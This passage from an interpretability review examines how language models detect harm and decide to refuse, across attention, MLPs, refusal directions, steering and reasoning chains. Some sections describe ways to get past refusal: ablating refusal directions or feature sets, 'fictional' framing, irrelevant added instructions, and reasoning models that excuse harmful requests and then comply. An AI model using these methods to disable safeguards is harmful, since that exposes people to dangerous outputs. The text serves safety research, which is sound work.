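Another experiment added phrases that present a request as fiction or satire. In one Gemma example, the word "fictional" sharply weakened the refusal features, and reversing the harm features then had much less additional effect than it did without the word. This suggests that the model doesn't simply add up a fixed score for each cue, because then "fictional" could lower the total but wouldn't change how much the harm features contribute.

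The result could also be a floor effect. The added phrases weakened Gemma's refusal features by 72% on average, so reversing the harm features could reduce them little further. As with "poetic", it's unclear whether "fictional" changes the scores of other words.

### Backup features and interactions

Removing one feature may have little effect if another feature has the same effect on the model. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of features whose removal would make the same two models comply with a harmful request. They found such sets for 70% of 861 requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features made Llama comply with none of the requests and Gemma with five.

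Many of the features in these sets were initially inactive, but removing them still had an effect. When the researchers removed only the active features instead of the whole sets, the number of requests that got a harmful answer fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They concluded that the inactive features were backups, which switch on when the active ones are gone.

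In Llama, however, most of these backups can't be second detectors of harm. About three quarters of them switched on after the removal, and about 97% of those did so at the token that marks the start of the text. That token comes before the request, so the request can't affect it, and the removal itself must have changed the activations there. In Gemma, the backups switched on at many tokens, so some could be responding to the request.

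Prakash and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They trained a *factorization machine*, a classifier that gives weight to pairs of features as well as to single ones:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, x_i x_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. Suppose each of two features raises the score by 0.2 when active alone, and the pair has a weight of 0.5. Both together then raise the score by 0.9. A model with such interactions could refuse two passages that are harmful only in combination.

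Prakash and colleagues used this classifier to choose more features to remove from Llama. Removing only these features worked on 330 of the 372 requests mentioned above, compared with 101 for features chosen by an ordinary linear classifier, which has no weights for pairs of features. The researchers take this as evidence that refusal depends on interactions between features.

However, the researchers used prior knowledge to pick features with the factorization machine, choosing ones that resembled features they already knew to be critical, while with the linear classifier they took the features with the largest weights. That prior knowledge could explain much of the difference in results. In Gemma, the features found with the factorization machine worked on only eight requests.

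### Dividing the work between attention and the MLPs

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measured what each part of a layer contributes. It compared the base and chat versions of 18 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Measurements in the chat versions were taken just before the first token of the answer.

They first trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using either what attention adds to the activations or what the MLP adds. Attention gave the better signal in all 36 models, especially in early layers. They then measured how far the activations favour a refusal:

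$$R = \log \sum_{\text{refusal tokens}} e^{z} \;-\; \log \sum_{\text{compliance tokens}} e^{z},$$

where $z$ is the score that the model would give a token if it had to choose its next one from the current activations. $R$ is the log-odds that a reply opens with a token typical of refusing instead of one typical of complying. The change in $R$ after each attention or MLP step shows how much that step favours refusal.

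In all 18 chat models, the MLPs together raised $R$ more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and this gap was larger than the one from attention. Most of the MLPs' gap came from those in the last quarter of the network. This agrees with the single-word study's result for Qwen3.5-4B.

The design of transformers partly explains why attention makes harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart at the last template token. That token is the same in every prompt, so its activations can only get information about the request through attention. The design doesn't explain why the MLPs play a large role in favouring refusal tokens, because attention could have done that too.

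### What training adds

Chat training increased the MLPs' contribution to refusing harmful requests in all 18 pairs of base and chat models, and the median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. The training didn't consistently make harmfulness easier to read from the activations.

Weng and colleagues also checked whether the MLPs' stronger effect was specific to refusal words by comparing them with 16 matched sets of other words. The MLPs' effect on refusal words was 1.1 times their typical effect on the other sets in the base models, and 4.2 times in the chat models. They had measured base models at the end of the plain text and chat models at the end of the template, which could have distorted the comparison. The increase remained when they repeated the comparison in six pairs with identical input and positions.

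The exploratory study *harmfulness directions in olmo* fits this account. Harmfulness directions computed late in pretraining, before any chat training, had a modest effect on the finished chat model, but those computed after chat training steered it much more effectively.

Training seems to strengthen the link between harm and refusal more than it improves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This would explain why the choice of training answers can change how strongly a single word triggers refusal, as in Kim and Kim's experiment.

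### Swapping signals between two requests

To test the pathway causally, Weng and colleagues used matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They copied what attention added in several layers during the harmful run into the harmless run, but only at the last position before the answer, so the template stayed intact. In a third condition, they made the same swap but restored what the later MLPs had added in the original harmless run.

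This table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused, without visible reasoning:

| Model | Unmodified | Attention swapped | Attention swapped, MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, information from attention was enough to cause many refusals, and most of this effect depended on the later MLPs. The reverse swap, from harmless to harmful requests, raised compliance from 4 to 22 in Gemma, and restoring the MLPs brought it back to 5. The same swap had hardly any effect in Llama.

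Restoring any later part of the network to its original state might undo a swap, so the researchers also compared restoring MLPs with restoring attention in the same layers, using new pairs of requests. Restoring the MLPs removed 27% of the swap's effect on $R$ in Llama, 79% in Qwen3 and 83% in Gemma. Restoring attention removed at most 19% and sometimes made the effect larger.

A second control restored randomly chosen MLPs from the layers after the swap. For swaps from harmful to harmless requests, this removed 49% of the effect in Llama, 30% in Qwen3 and 74% in Gemma, compared with 64%, 65% and 82% for the selected MLPs. The effect therefore seems to be spread over many later MLPs, particularly in Gemma.

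Qwen3.5-9B is an exception. The swap didn't change how often it refused, and restoring the MLPs removed less than a fifth of the swap's small effect on $R$. If it uses the same substitute for ordinary attention as the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, that might be part of the reason. The swap also had little effect on refusals in models that reasoned before answering.

### From a cue to the first word

Together, these studies suggest a route from an alarming word to a refusal, though the evidence is stronger for the later steps:

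| Step | Main evidence | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Words activate features for particular harms | Features respond to matching words | No |
| The end of the instruction carries a judgment of harm | Requests cluster by harmfulness, and steering changes the model's answer about harm | Partly; where the judgment forms is an inference |
| Attention brings information about harm to the last template token | Swapping attention's contribution changes refusals | Yes, in three models |
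| Later MLPs turn this information into a preference for refusing | Restoring the MLPs undoes most of the change | Yes, in the same three models |
| The refusal direction affects the reply | Removing or adding it changes refusals | Yes, in 13 models |

No experiment has followed one cue through all five steps, and the studies used different models. Attention may also carry information about harm from several earlier tokens, not just the last token of the instruction. An experimenter could check this by blocking attention from the template tokens to one earlier token at a time.

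### Which pooling rules this route allows

Every attention and MLP step adds something to the activations at its position. The final reading along the refusal direction, before the model rescales its activations to choose a word, is therefore an exact sum:

$$\hat{r}\cdot x_{\text{final}} = \hat{r}\cdot x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \hat{r}\cdot \text{Attn} + \sum_{\text{layers}} \hat{r}\cdot \text{MLP}.$$

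This equation holds for any direction in any transformer of this kind, and it adds up the contributions of layers, not of sentences, so it doesn't mean that the model follows the sum rule for harm cues. Each attention head delivers a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the MLPs can then transform that information non-additively.

A simplified MLP unit shows how much difference this can make. Suppose attention delivers two harm scores, $a$ and $b$, and the unit outputs

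$$\max(0,\; a + b - 0.5).$$

One weak cue of 0.3 gives an output of zero, and two such cues give 0.1, so the unit responds only when the total passes a threshold. With other weights, a unit can compute $\max(0, a - b)$, and adding $b$ gives the larger of the two scores. The same kind of network can therefore implement a sum or a maximum. If the heads have already averaged the cues, the MLPs can also apply a threshold to that average.

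Attention gathers the information and MLPs turn it into refusal, but this doesn't show how the model pools signs of harm. It does narrow down where added text could cause dilution. The text could weaken what attention delivers to the template tokens, or it could make the later MLPs respond less to a signal that arrives at full strength.

Almost all of these experiments used single short requests, so they can't show which of the two happens in a long document. The exceptions include the studies of multi-turn attacks and of prompts with up to 16 harmful examples, but those studies varied the harmful conversation rather than the amount of harmless text around a fixed cue.

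Directions computed from short requests may not work in longer prompts. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request made several models refuse less. In Qwen3-1.7B, the added instructions also changed the geometry of refusal, and steering along a direction computed without them wasn't enough to restore refusal. A weaker reading along the original direction could therefore mean either that the harm signal has faded or that the model now represents refusal in a slightly different direction.

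A useful experiment would place the same harmful request in longer and longer harmless text and recompute the harmfulness and refusal directions at each length. If the harmfulness signal at the template tokens weakened as the text grew, attention would be diluting the signs of harm. If only the refusal signal weakened, the failure would come later, where the MLPs convert the harmfulness signal into a refusal signal.

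## Whether refusal rises gradually or switches on as harm increases

When a model combines signs of harm into a score, a small increase in that score might make refusal slightly more likely, or it might switch the model from always complying to always refusing. Researchers have looked for this difference in a signal in the activations, the probability that the reply opens with a refusal, and the final label of "refused" or "complied". Each of these can appear to change abruptly when the others do not.

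### Signal, probability and label

Suppose the signal is the log-odds of a refusing opening, and the software always picks the more probable opening:

| Signal (log-odds) | Probability of a refusing opening (%) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | Complied |
| −1 | 27 | Complied |
| −0.1 | 48 | Complied |
| 0.1 | 52 | Refused |
| 1 | 73 | Refused |
| 3 | 95 | Refused |

The label switches between 48% and 52%, even though the signal and the probability barely change over that range. If the software instead drew the opening at random according to these probabilities, the share of refusals over many replies would rise as gradually as the probability. A hard threshold can also look gradual when the refusal rate is averaged over many prompts.

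### Worse intent in similar words

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) made requests more harmful in five steps while keeping the wording as similar as possible. In the paper's example of this *severity ladder*, the user first asks for help with a monthly budget, then with moving money to avoid a bank fee, keeping cash deposits under a reporting threshold, hiding income from the tax authority, and finally laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The wording still becomes more alarming, since only the last request contains "launder" and "illegal".

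The paper gives a refusal rate for every level only for OLMo-3:

| Model | Refusal of the harmful requests |
|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17% from the mildest level to the worst |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 10 at baseline; 40–70% at three finer levels near the boundary |
| GPT-oss-20b | Nearly all or nothing, with 5.6% of requests in the middle |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No rates by level |

OLMo's figures show no curve. One refusal in six requests would give a rate of 17%, so the differences between levels may come from single requests. The model isn't generally unwilling to refuse, since it turned down 62% of the harmful requests in another test. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model responds more to surface signs of harm in a request than to the intent behind it.

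At some levels of harm, Llama refuses 40% to 70% of requests. These rates are averages for each level, and a mixture of requests that it always refuses and requests that it never refuses would produce the same rates.

The GPT-oss-20b result is better evidence of a switch, because it uses the refusal rate of each request separately. For almost every request, the model refused either nearly every time or almost never. This doesn't establish a sharp threshold, because a smooth logistic curve could produce the same pattern. On such a curve, the model refuses 95% of the time at log-odds of +3 and 5% of the time at −3. If harm rises in large steps from one request to the next, most requests will fall outside that range. GPT-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, so any switch could happen in its reasoning.

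We can't tell from the internal readings whether refusal rises gradually or switches on, because Reblitz-Richardson does not break them down by level. A companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), explains that readings can also mislead when refusal is already near its ceiling. Llama refused some requests 83% to 100% of the time. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped internal signals between pairs of these requests, the refusal signal moved erratically, while the signal for moral judgement moved consistently. The swap was therefore working, but refusal had little room to rise.

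Results from GPT-oss-20b are similarly weak evidence that a gradual internal change underlies the abrupt switch from refusing to complying. Reblitz-Richardson added text to the model's reasoning that argued a harmful request was innocent, and at first this reversed none of seven refusals. In a later series of increasingly strong arguments, the strongest reversed six of ten, and five of ten when repeated. The refusal signal fell steadily as the arguments got stronger, but the model's activations moved as far along about one in five random directions, so the movement wasn't specific to refusal.

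### How much of its moral judgement a model uses

If the refusal rate stays flat as intent worsens, the harm score may never reach the threshold, or intent may barely affect the score. Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment is relevant to the second possibility.

It used 42 pairs of similar requests on which OLMo makes opposite moral judgements. Copying internal signals from one request of a pair into the other changed two readings at the end of the prompt, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the signal that lies along a few directions separating moral from neutral text, and measured how much of the full effect remained:

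| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement retained (%) | Effect on refusal retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 46 | 27 |
| 8 | 59 | 22 |
| 16 | 66 | 24 |

Copying the harmfulness direction alone retained 33% of the effect on refusal. The broader moral content thus added nothing to refusal beyond what harmfulness contributed, though it did add to moral judgement. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside all 16 moral directions.

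A simple formula fits the last column:

$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min\left(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgement}}(k)\right),$$

where $k$ is the number of directions copied and $R$ is the share of the effect retained. This resembles a threshold, but $k$ measures how much of the model's moral content the experimenter copied, not how harmful the request was. The formula doesn't describe how refusal responds to worse requests.

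The contrast between refusal and judgement is also less certain than it appears in the table. A direct comparison gave a difference of 21 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. In another test, removing the direction for moral judgement raised OLMo's refusal rate from 62% to 74%, while removing random directions had no effect. So moral judgement may have some influence on refusal even in this model.

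Llama seems to use much more of its moral judgement. At layer 12, the moral directions retained 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while harmfulness alone retained 59% of the effect on refusal. In OLMo, the moral directions at the same layer retained 43% of the effect on refusal and 53% of the effect on judgement. Qwen fell in between, but the result was inconclusive because there were only 19 pairs. GPT-oss-20b's refusal direction resembles its harmfulness direction more than the rest of its moral content, but this is only a correlation.

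This could help explain why Llama refuses requests on the ladder that OLMo answers. If so, the two models differ in what goes into the harm score, and their refusal rates can't show which one has the sharper threshold.

### Rules fitted to internal features

Another approach is to fit an explicit rule that predicts refusal from a model's internal features. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for Llama-3.2-3B. From 12,288 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 10, they kept 75 whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They used these to predict the logarithm of the probability that the reply begins with "I can't":

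$$\hat{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{75} w_j x_j, \qquad \text{predict refusal if } \hat{y} \geq \tau.$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the token that ends the user's turn, $w_j$ is its fitted weight, and $\tau$ is the cut-off that best separated refusals from other replies. The rule is additive, with no conditions and no terms for pairs of features.

It predicts refusal only modestly well:

| Test prompts | Accuracy of the rule (%) | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome (%) |
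|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Harmful only | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 63.9 | 50.0 |

Habibi and colleagues therefore describe the rule as only a rough approximation of the model's actual decision boundary. Part of the error comes from what the rule predicts, the probability of "I can't". That phrase covers about 88% of the model's refusals, and even its true probability ranks a refused prompt above an answered one only 76% of the time.

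An additive rule gives each feature the same weight in every prompt, so it can't count a feature as a sign of harm only in certain contexts. One feature, for example, responds to conspiracy theories in harmful prompts and to corporate email tasks in harmless ones. Prakash and colleagues' rule, described earlier, had terms for pairs of features that could capture this difference, though their evidence that such pairs matter was weak.

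More harm in the prompt doesn't always mean more refusal. The refusal rate fell from 36.9% when a feature for generalisations about religious and ethnic groups was moderately active to 26.7% when it was highly active. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the model's safety training. A weighted sum of cues can fit this result if the feature has a negative weight, but then the feature is not a harm cue for this model.

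The cut-off is hard to interpret as a threshold. For harmful prompts it was −27.95, which would be a probability of less than one in a trillion if read as a log-probability. Yet in the same paper, the model gives "I can't" an average probability of 63% on harmful prompts. The fitted formula has no constant term, which may have shifted its scale. The cut-off also turns a number into a yes-or-no prediction, so it would exist even if the model's probability of refusing rose gradually.

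Adding effects on a log-probability scale can also produce probabilities above 100%. An increase of 2 multiplies the probability by about 7.4, which can take it from 1% to 7.4% but would take it from 50% to 369%. Adding effects on a log-odds scale always keeps the probability below 100%. For example, an increase of 2 takes it from 50% to 88%.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) used log-odds in a simpler rule for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with one term for actual harm (weight 5.12) and one for alarming words (weight 2.20). The model refused 59% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, but removing such words from harmful requests left refusal at 100%. This suggests actual harm matters more. However, the weights can't show whether the two effects add together, because the model already refuses every harmful request without alarming words, so adding them can't raise refusal further.

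### Build-up across layers

Refusal can also build up within a single pass through the network. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tracked this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question in its original multiple-choice form and again as an open question.

The *tuned lens* method trains a small translator for each layer to estimate the final next-token probabilities from that layer's activations. The probability of "I" served as the measure of refusal in Llama, because "I" opened 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

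On open questions that Llama usually refuses, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25. In Qwen it rose from about layer 16 to layer 35. When the models had to answer with a letter, the probability of a refusal stayed near zero at every layer, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen.

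These curves are averages over groups of questions. The jump to a letter must be fairly abrupt for most individual questions, because an average can't rise quickly if the individual curves rise slowly or at very different layers. The gradual rise in refusal is less informative, since it could be an average of sudden jumps at different layers. It also shows how refusal changes with depth in the network, not with the amount of harm, so a probability that builds up over 15 layers could still depend very sharply on how harmful the question is.

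The instruction to reply with a single letter caused most of the drop in refusals. Among questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the refusal probability was still 34% to 52% when the prompt only introduced the question as multiple-choice. It fell to about 5% when the prompt also asked for only a letter.

Some drop is unavoidable, because the probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one, so a likely answer letter leaves less for "I". But the activations also changed. At layer 11, their cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that Llama usually refused and under 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, compared with about 0.03 for ordinary harmless prompts. The difference between open and multiple-choice questions was weak in Qwen.

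Epifantsev and colleagues also disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, this lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 77% to 65% and raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The letter heads therefore suppress refusal to some extent, but disabling them restored only a small part of it in Llama and none in Qwen.

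The internal signal may settle before the first-token probability does. Reblitz-Richardson found that in Llama, copying in signals from a less harmful request lowered the refusal reading at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16. The build-up that Epifantsev and colleagues measured ends well after that layer. OLMo's reading could still be lowered at layer 16. In larger models, too, the signal is clearest late in the network. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-Next-80B, the internal refusal reading at layer 42 had the strongest correlation (0.835) with how confidently the model refused.

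### The shape of the steering curve

Steering allows an experimenter to raise the internal signal without changing the prompt. Joad and colleagues tested their 11 refusal directions at several strengths. This table shows how often Gemma-2-9B refused 100 harmless prompts with three of them:

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
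| Help with crimes | 22% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

The average refusal rates rise over a wide range of steering strengths. Their starting point is unclear, because Joad and colleagues chose prompts so that the unmodified model refused half of them, yet the rate was lower under mild steering *towards* refusal, which shouldn't have reduced it. The labels used to choose the prompts may not have matched the model's responses when it was run again.

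Steering could raise these rates by lowering the threshold, or by making the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To separate the two, *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) borrows a standard model from signal detection theory, in which the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves and the system refuses everything above a fixed threshold. With $H$ as the share of harmful requests refused, $F$ as the share of harmless ones refused, and $z$ as the function that converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve,

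$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H) + z(F)\right).$$

A larger $d'$ means that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. As the strength of the general safety direction rose from 10 to 30, the refusal rate rose from 95% to 97% on harmful prompts and from 25% to 59% on harmless ones. After the usual small correction for rates near 0% or 100%, $c$ falls from about −0.5 to −1.0 and $d'$ from 2.3 to 1.6. Steering therefore acted much like lowering the threshold, and it may also have made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. The fall in $d'$ is less certain because the model already refused almost all the harmful prompts.

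Removing a refusal direction can reduce refusals less evenly. Reblitz-Richardson's removal left Llama's refusal rate at 90% at half strength and lowered it to 47.5% at full strength. Moral judgement was already less accurate at half strength, so the intervention was affecting the model before the refusal rate changed. Either a threshold or a smooth curve that starts near its ceiling would explain this.

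Steering is no longer a useful test when it is very strong. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two small Qwen3 models refused more unsafe requests as steering increased, with a peak of 90% to 95% in the larger one, but refusal then fell to almost zero, probably because the steering had disrupted the model's processing. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested 18 strengths of steering away from refusal on 200 requests and found that average refusal sometimes fell and then rose again.

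These curves are averages over many prompts. *Refusal Is More Than A Single Direction*, an undated draft by Mann, Caspary and colleagues, examines single prompts and proposes that harmfulness triggers refusal above a threshold. For a given prompt, the researchers started with one steering strength at which Gemma-3-4B complied and another at which it refused. They repeatedly tested the midpoint and kept the half of the range in which the reply changed. However much they narrowed the range, they saw only clear compliance or clear refusal.

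This procedure would find a "tipping point" even if the probability of refusal rose gradually, because it needs only two strengths with different labels, and halving the range always leaves such a pair. If the software always picked the most probable token, the switch would look perfectly sharp, as in the example at the start of this section. The draft also reports that the strength needed varied greatly between prompts, which would be enough to make a curve averaged across prompts look smooth.

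Labelling replies only as "refused" or "complied" can make a gradual change look like a switch. Habibi and colleagues sorted replies into nine types, including selective refusals and answers with a disclaimer, before reducing them to those two labels. Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers on four levels of harm and found that, for malicious requests, OpenAI's newer training shifted these answers from high harm towards low. The two-way labels would count both high-harm and low-harm answers as compliance.

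## Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a *chain of thought*, often many sentences long, before they reply. Attention can draw on this text as well as the prompt, so the harm score at the end of the prompt may not be final. The reasoning could add evidence to that score, reverse a first decision, or merely explain a decision the model has already made.

The last possibility can be tested by sampling several chains of thought from the same prompt. Nothing random happens until the software draws the first token of the reasoning, so if the decision is complete by then, every chain should end in the same outcome.

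### Five chains of thought from one prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open models on 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought, and for each chain five replies. Another model scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. This table gives the average standard deviation of the scores, first over all the replies to a prompt and then over replies that share a chain of thought:

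| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The first three models are *distilled*, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a larger model. GPT-OSS-20B learned partly through reinforcement learning, including practice in applying safety rules as it reasons.

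Fixing the chain of thought cut the variation by 38% to 49% in the distilled models and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. The smaller drops may come partly from comparing groups of different sizes. If 5% of replies complied at random, regardless of the reasoning, the standard deviation would average about 0.18 in groups of 25 replies but only 0.09 in groups of five, because most groups of five would contain no compliant reply.

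But group size can't explain a 93% drop or the results on some individual prompts. When asked for instructions on identity theft, the Llama model always complied fully after two of its five chains of thought and always refused after the other three. The decision on such prompts can't have come before the reasoning.

Most prompts gave much more consistent results, especially in GPT-OSS-20B. This doesn't prove that the decision came first, since a model could work through the question each time and always reach the same answer.

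### The first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where in the chain of thought the outcome becomes fixed. They selected prompts on which different chains led to opposite outcomes, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, variation in the outcome fell sharply near the start, often after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole chain.

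They then started the Llama model's reasoning about the same request with different opening sentences and generated 15 completions of each. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and 0.00 when it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft".

The two openings name the same crime but differ in whose question it is, so a score based on alarming words would be nearly the same for both. In the published examples, every opening that described someone asking for the material scored 0.07 or less in the Llama model, while first-person openings scored anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Perhaps safety training taught the model to refuse users, and an opening without a user in it doesn't trigger what the model learned.

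The same sentences had similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which scored 1.00 and 0.13 on the two openings above. Both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, and Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the models inherited the pattern from this teacher. The researchers didn't try the sentences on a model with a different teacher, so the pattern could be more widespread. They also can't tell whether distillation explains the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, since that model's larger size could explain it instead.

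### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that reasoning contributes little to refusal. They trained a probe on four models' activations at the first token of the reasoning. Given one prompt the model went on to refuse and one it answered, the probe could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at its end, much as refusal features do in models that don't reason.

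But predicting a refusal before the reasoning starts doesn't show that the model has already decided. A probe that measured only how harmful a request is would predict refusal fairly well even if the model decided entirely during its reasoning. Ri and colleagues reduced this problem by testing harmful and harmless prompts separately, but some harmful requests are still much worse than others. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared predictions from activations with predictions from the prompt's text, though it studied when a model decides to intervene, a task unrelated to refusal. Before the reasoning, activations predicted the decision little better than the text did, but by the end of the reasoning they predicted it almost perfectly.

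A probe may also pick up what the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe tested on multiple-choice questions identified the option a model was about to mention 79% of the time, but its final answer only 30%. One of the study's controls failed, so these figures are only suggestive. If the opening sentence largely settles the outcome, a probe that anticipates that sentence would seem to predict the decision.

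Some outcomes are also impossible to predict with a probe at the first token. All the identity-theft openings began with "Okay, so", and a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at "Okay" were the same whether the model went on to refuse or comply.

Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and sampled eight final answers from each shortened chain. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, their measure of disagreement is $4q(1-q)$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for full agreement. After the first 20% of the reasoning, it averaged less than 0.2 in every model, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. They compared this with a coin flip, which favors their result because many prompts give the same outcome every time anyway. The first 20% also includes the opening sentences, so the models could have decided there.

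The analysis of later sentences is harder to reconcile with real deliberation. Chains of thought often switch between arguments for refusing and arguments for complying. In about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the switch already agreed on whether to refuse or comply. In those cases, the model was writing as if the question were still open when the outcome was nearly settled.

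### Recognising a risk and then complying

Models sometimes identify a danger in their reasoning and comply anyway. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, the model had recognised the risk in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, this was true of 93.7% of unsafe answers.

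They sorted such cases from five models into three types:

| What the reasoning did after recognising the risk | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Treated a warning as enough to make an answer acceptable | 57–59 |
| Reinterpreted the request as innocent | 37–41 |
| Made a logical error | 2–5 |

When a model reinterprets a request as less harmful, its harm score for the request falls. Adding a warning doesn't necessarily lower the score. The model can still rate the request as dangerous and answer it, as if the threshold for refusal had risen. In the most common failure, therefore, the model detects the harm but answers anyway.

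In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) put 313 openly harmful requests to models given extra training in reasoning, mostly on maths and code. These models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the reasoning included a sentence that explained away the danger, for example by assuming the user was a security professional. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had also stated that the request was harmful or illegal.

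Yong and Bach's figure is lower than Mao and colleagues' partly because the definitions differ. Yong and Bach looked for sentences that justify complying, while Mao and colleagues also counted answers with a warning. If only reinterpretations count, DeepSeek-R1's share falls from 93.7% to about 38%, which is within Yong and Bach's range.

Yong and Bach also measured how a sentence that excuses the request changes activations inside one model, s1.1-7B. In 102 cases, they compared activations before and after the sentence along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. The compliance reading rose by 3.1 and the harmfulness reading fell by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer excused the request, the changes were −0.2 and +0.1. The model refused more often when they steered the harmfulness reading back up after the sentence.

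This is good evidence that an excuse in the reasoning can change the outcome, but not that the model keeps a running total, because the changes from sentence to sentence add up to the overall change by definition, whatever rule the model follows. An excuse also doesn't always lead to an unsafe answer. After Yong and Bach added safety examples to the training data, about 37% of the model's safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse.

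These excuses should carry no weight under the log-odds rule. The user didn't claim to be a security professional, so the model is treating its own guess as new evidence.

### A drop just before the reply

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to track a refusal score as models reasoned. In models with weak safety training, the score climbed, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

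The late drop in the refusal probe's score may not show that the model reversed a decision to refuse. The probe learned to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary replies in general conversations, so a high score during the reasoning may mean only that the model recognised a harmful subject. Disabling attention heads that lowered the score reduced harmful answers to below 10% in poorly aligned models, which is better evidence that something at this late stage affects the reply.

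Readings from a single token can be unreliable. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict whether seven reasoning models would give harmful answers. Probes that read only the last token ranked a harmful case above a harmless one 72.0% of the time on average. Taking the maximum score across the prompt and the reasoning raised this to 92.5%, and taking the average score raised it to 91.3%. For these probes, combining scores from many tokens mattered far more than the choice between maximum and average.

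### Removing refusal from a reasoning model

Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed refusal directions from their four models. When they computed the directions from the reasoning tokens, refusal rates on 487 prompts fell from 30–93% to 0.4–7.5%. The effect was weaker on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, where average compliance scores after the removal ranged from 0.50 to 0.89. Performance on maths, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%.

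They conclude that the method works less reliably in reasoning models than in models without reasoning, where Arditi and colleagues found that it had little effect on other abilities. The two studies used different prompts and scored replies differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Directions taken from the end of the prompt had low cosine similarity with those taken from the reasoning, which suggests that more than one direction affects the outcome.

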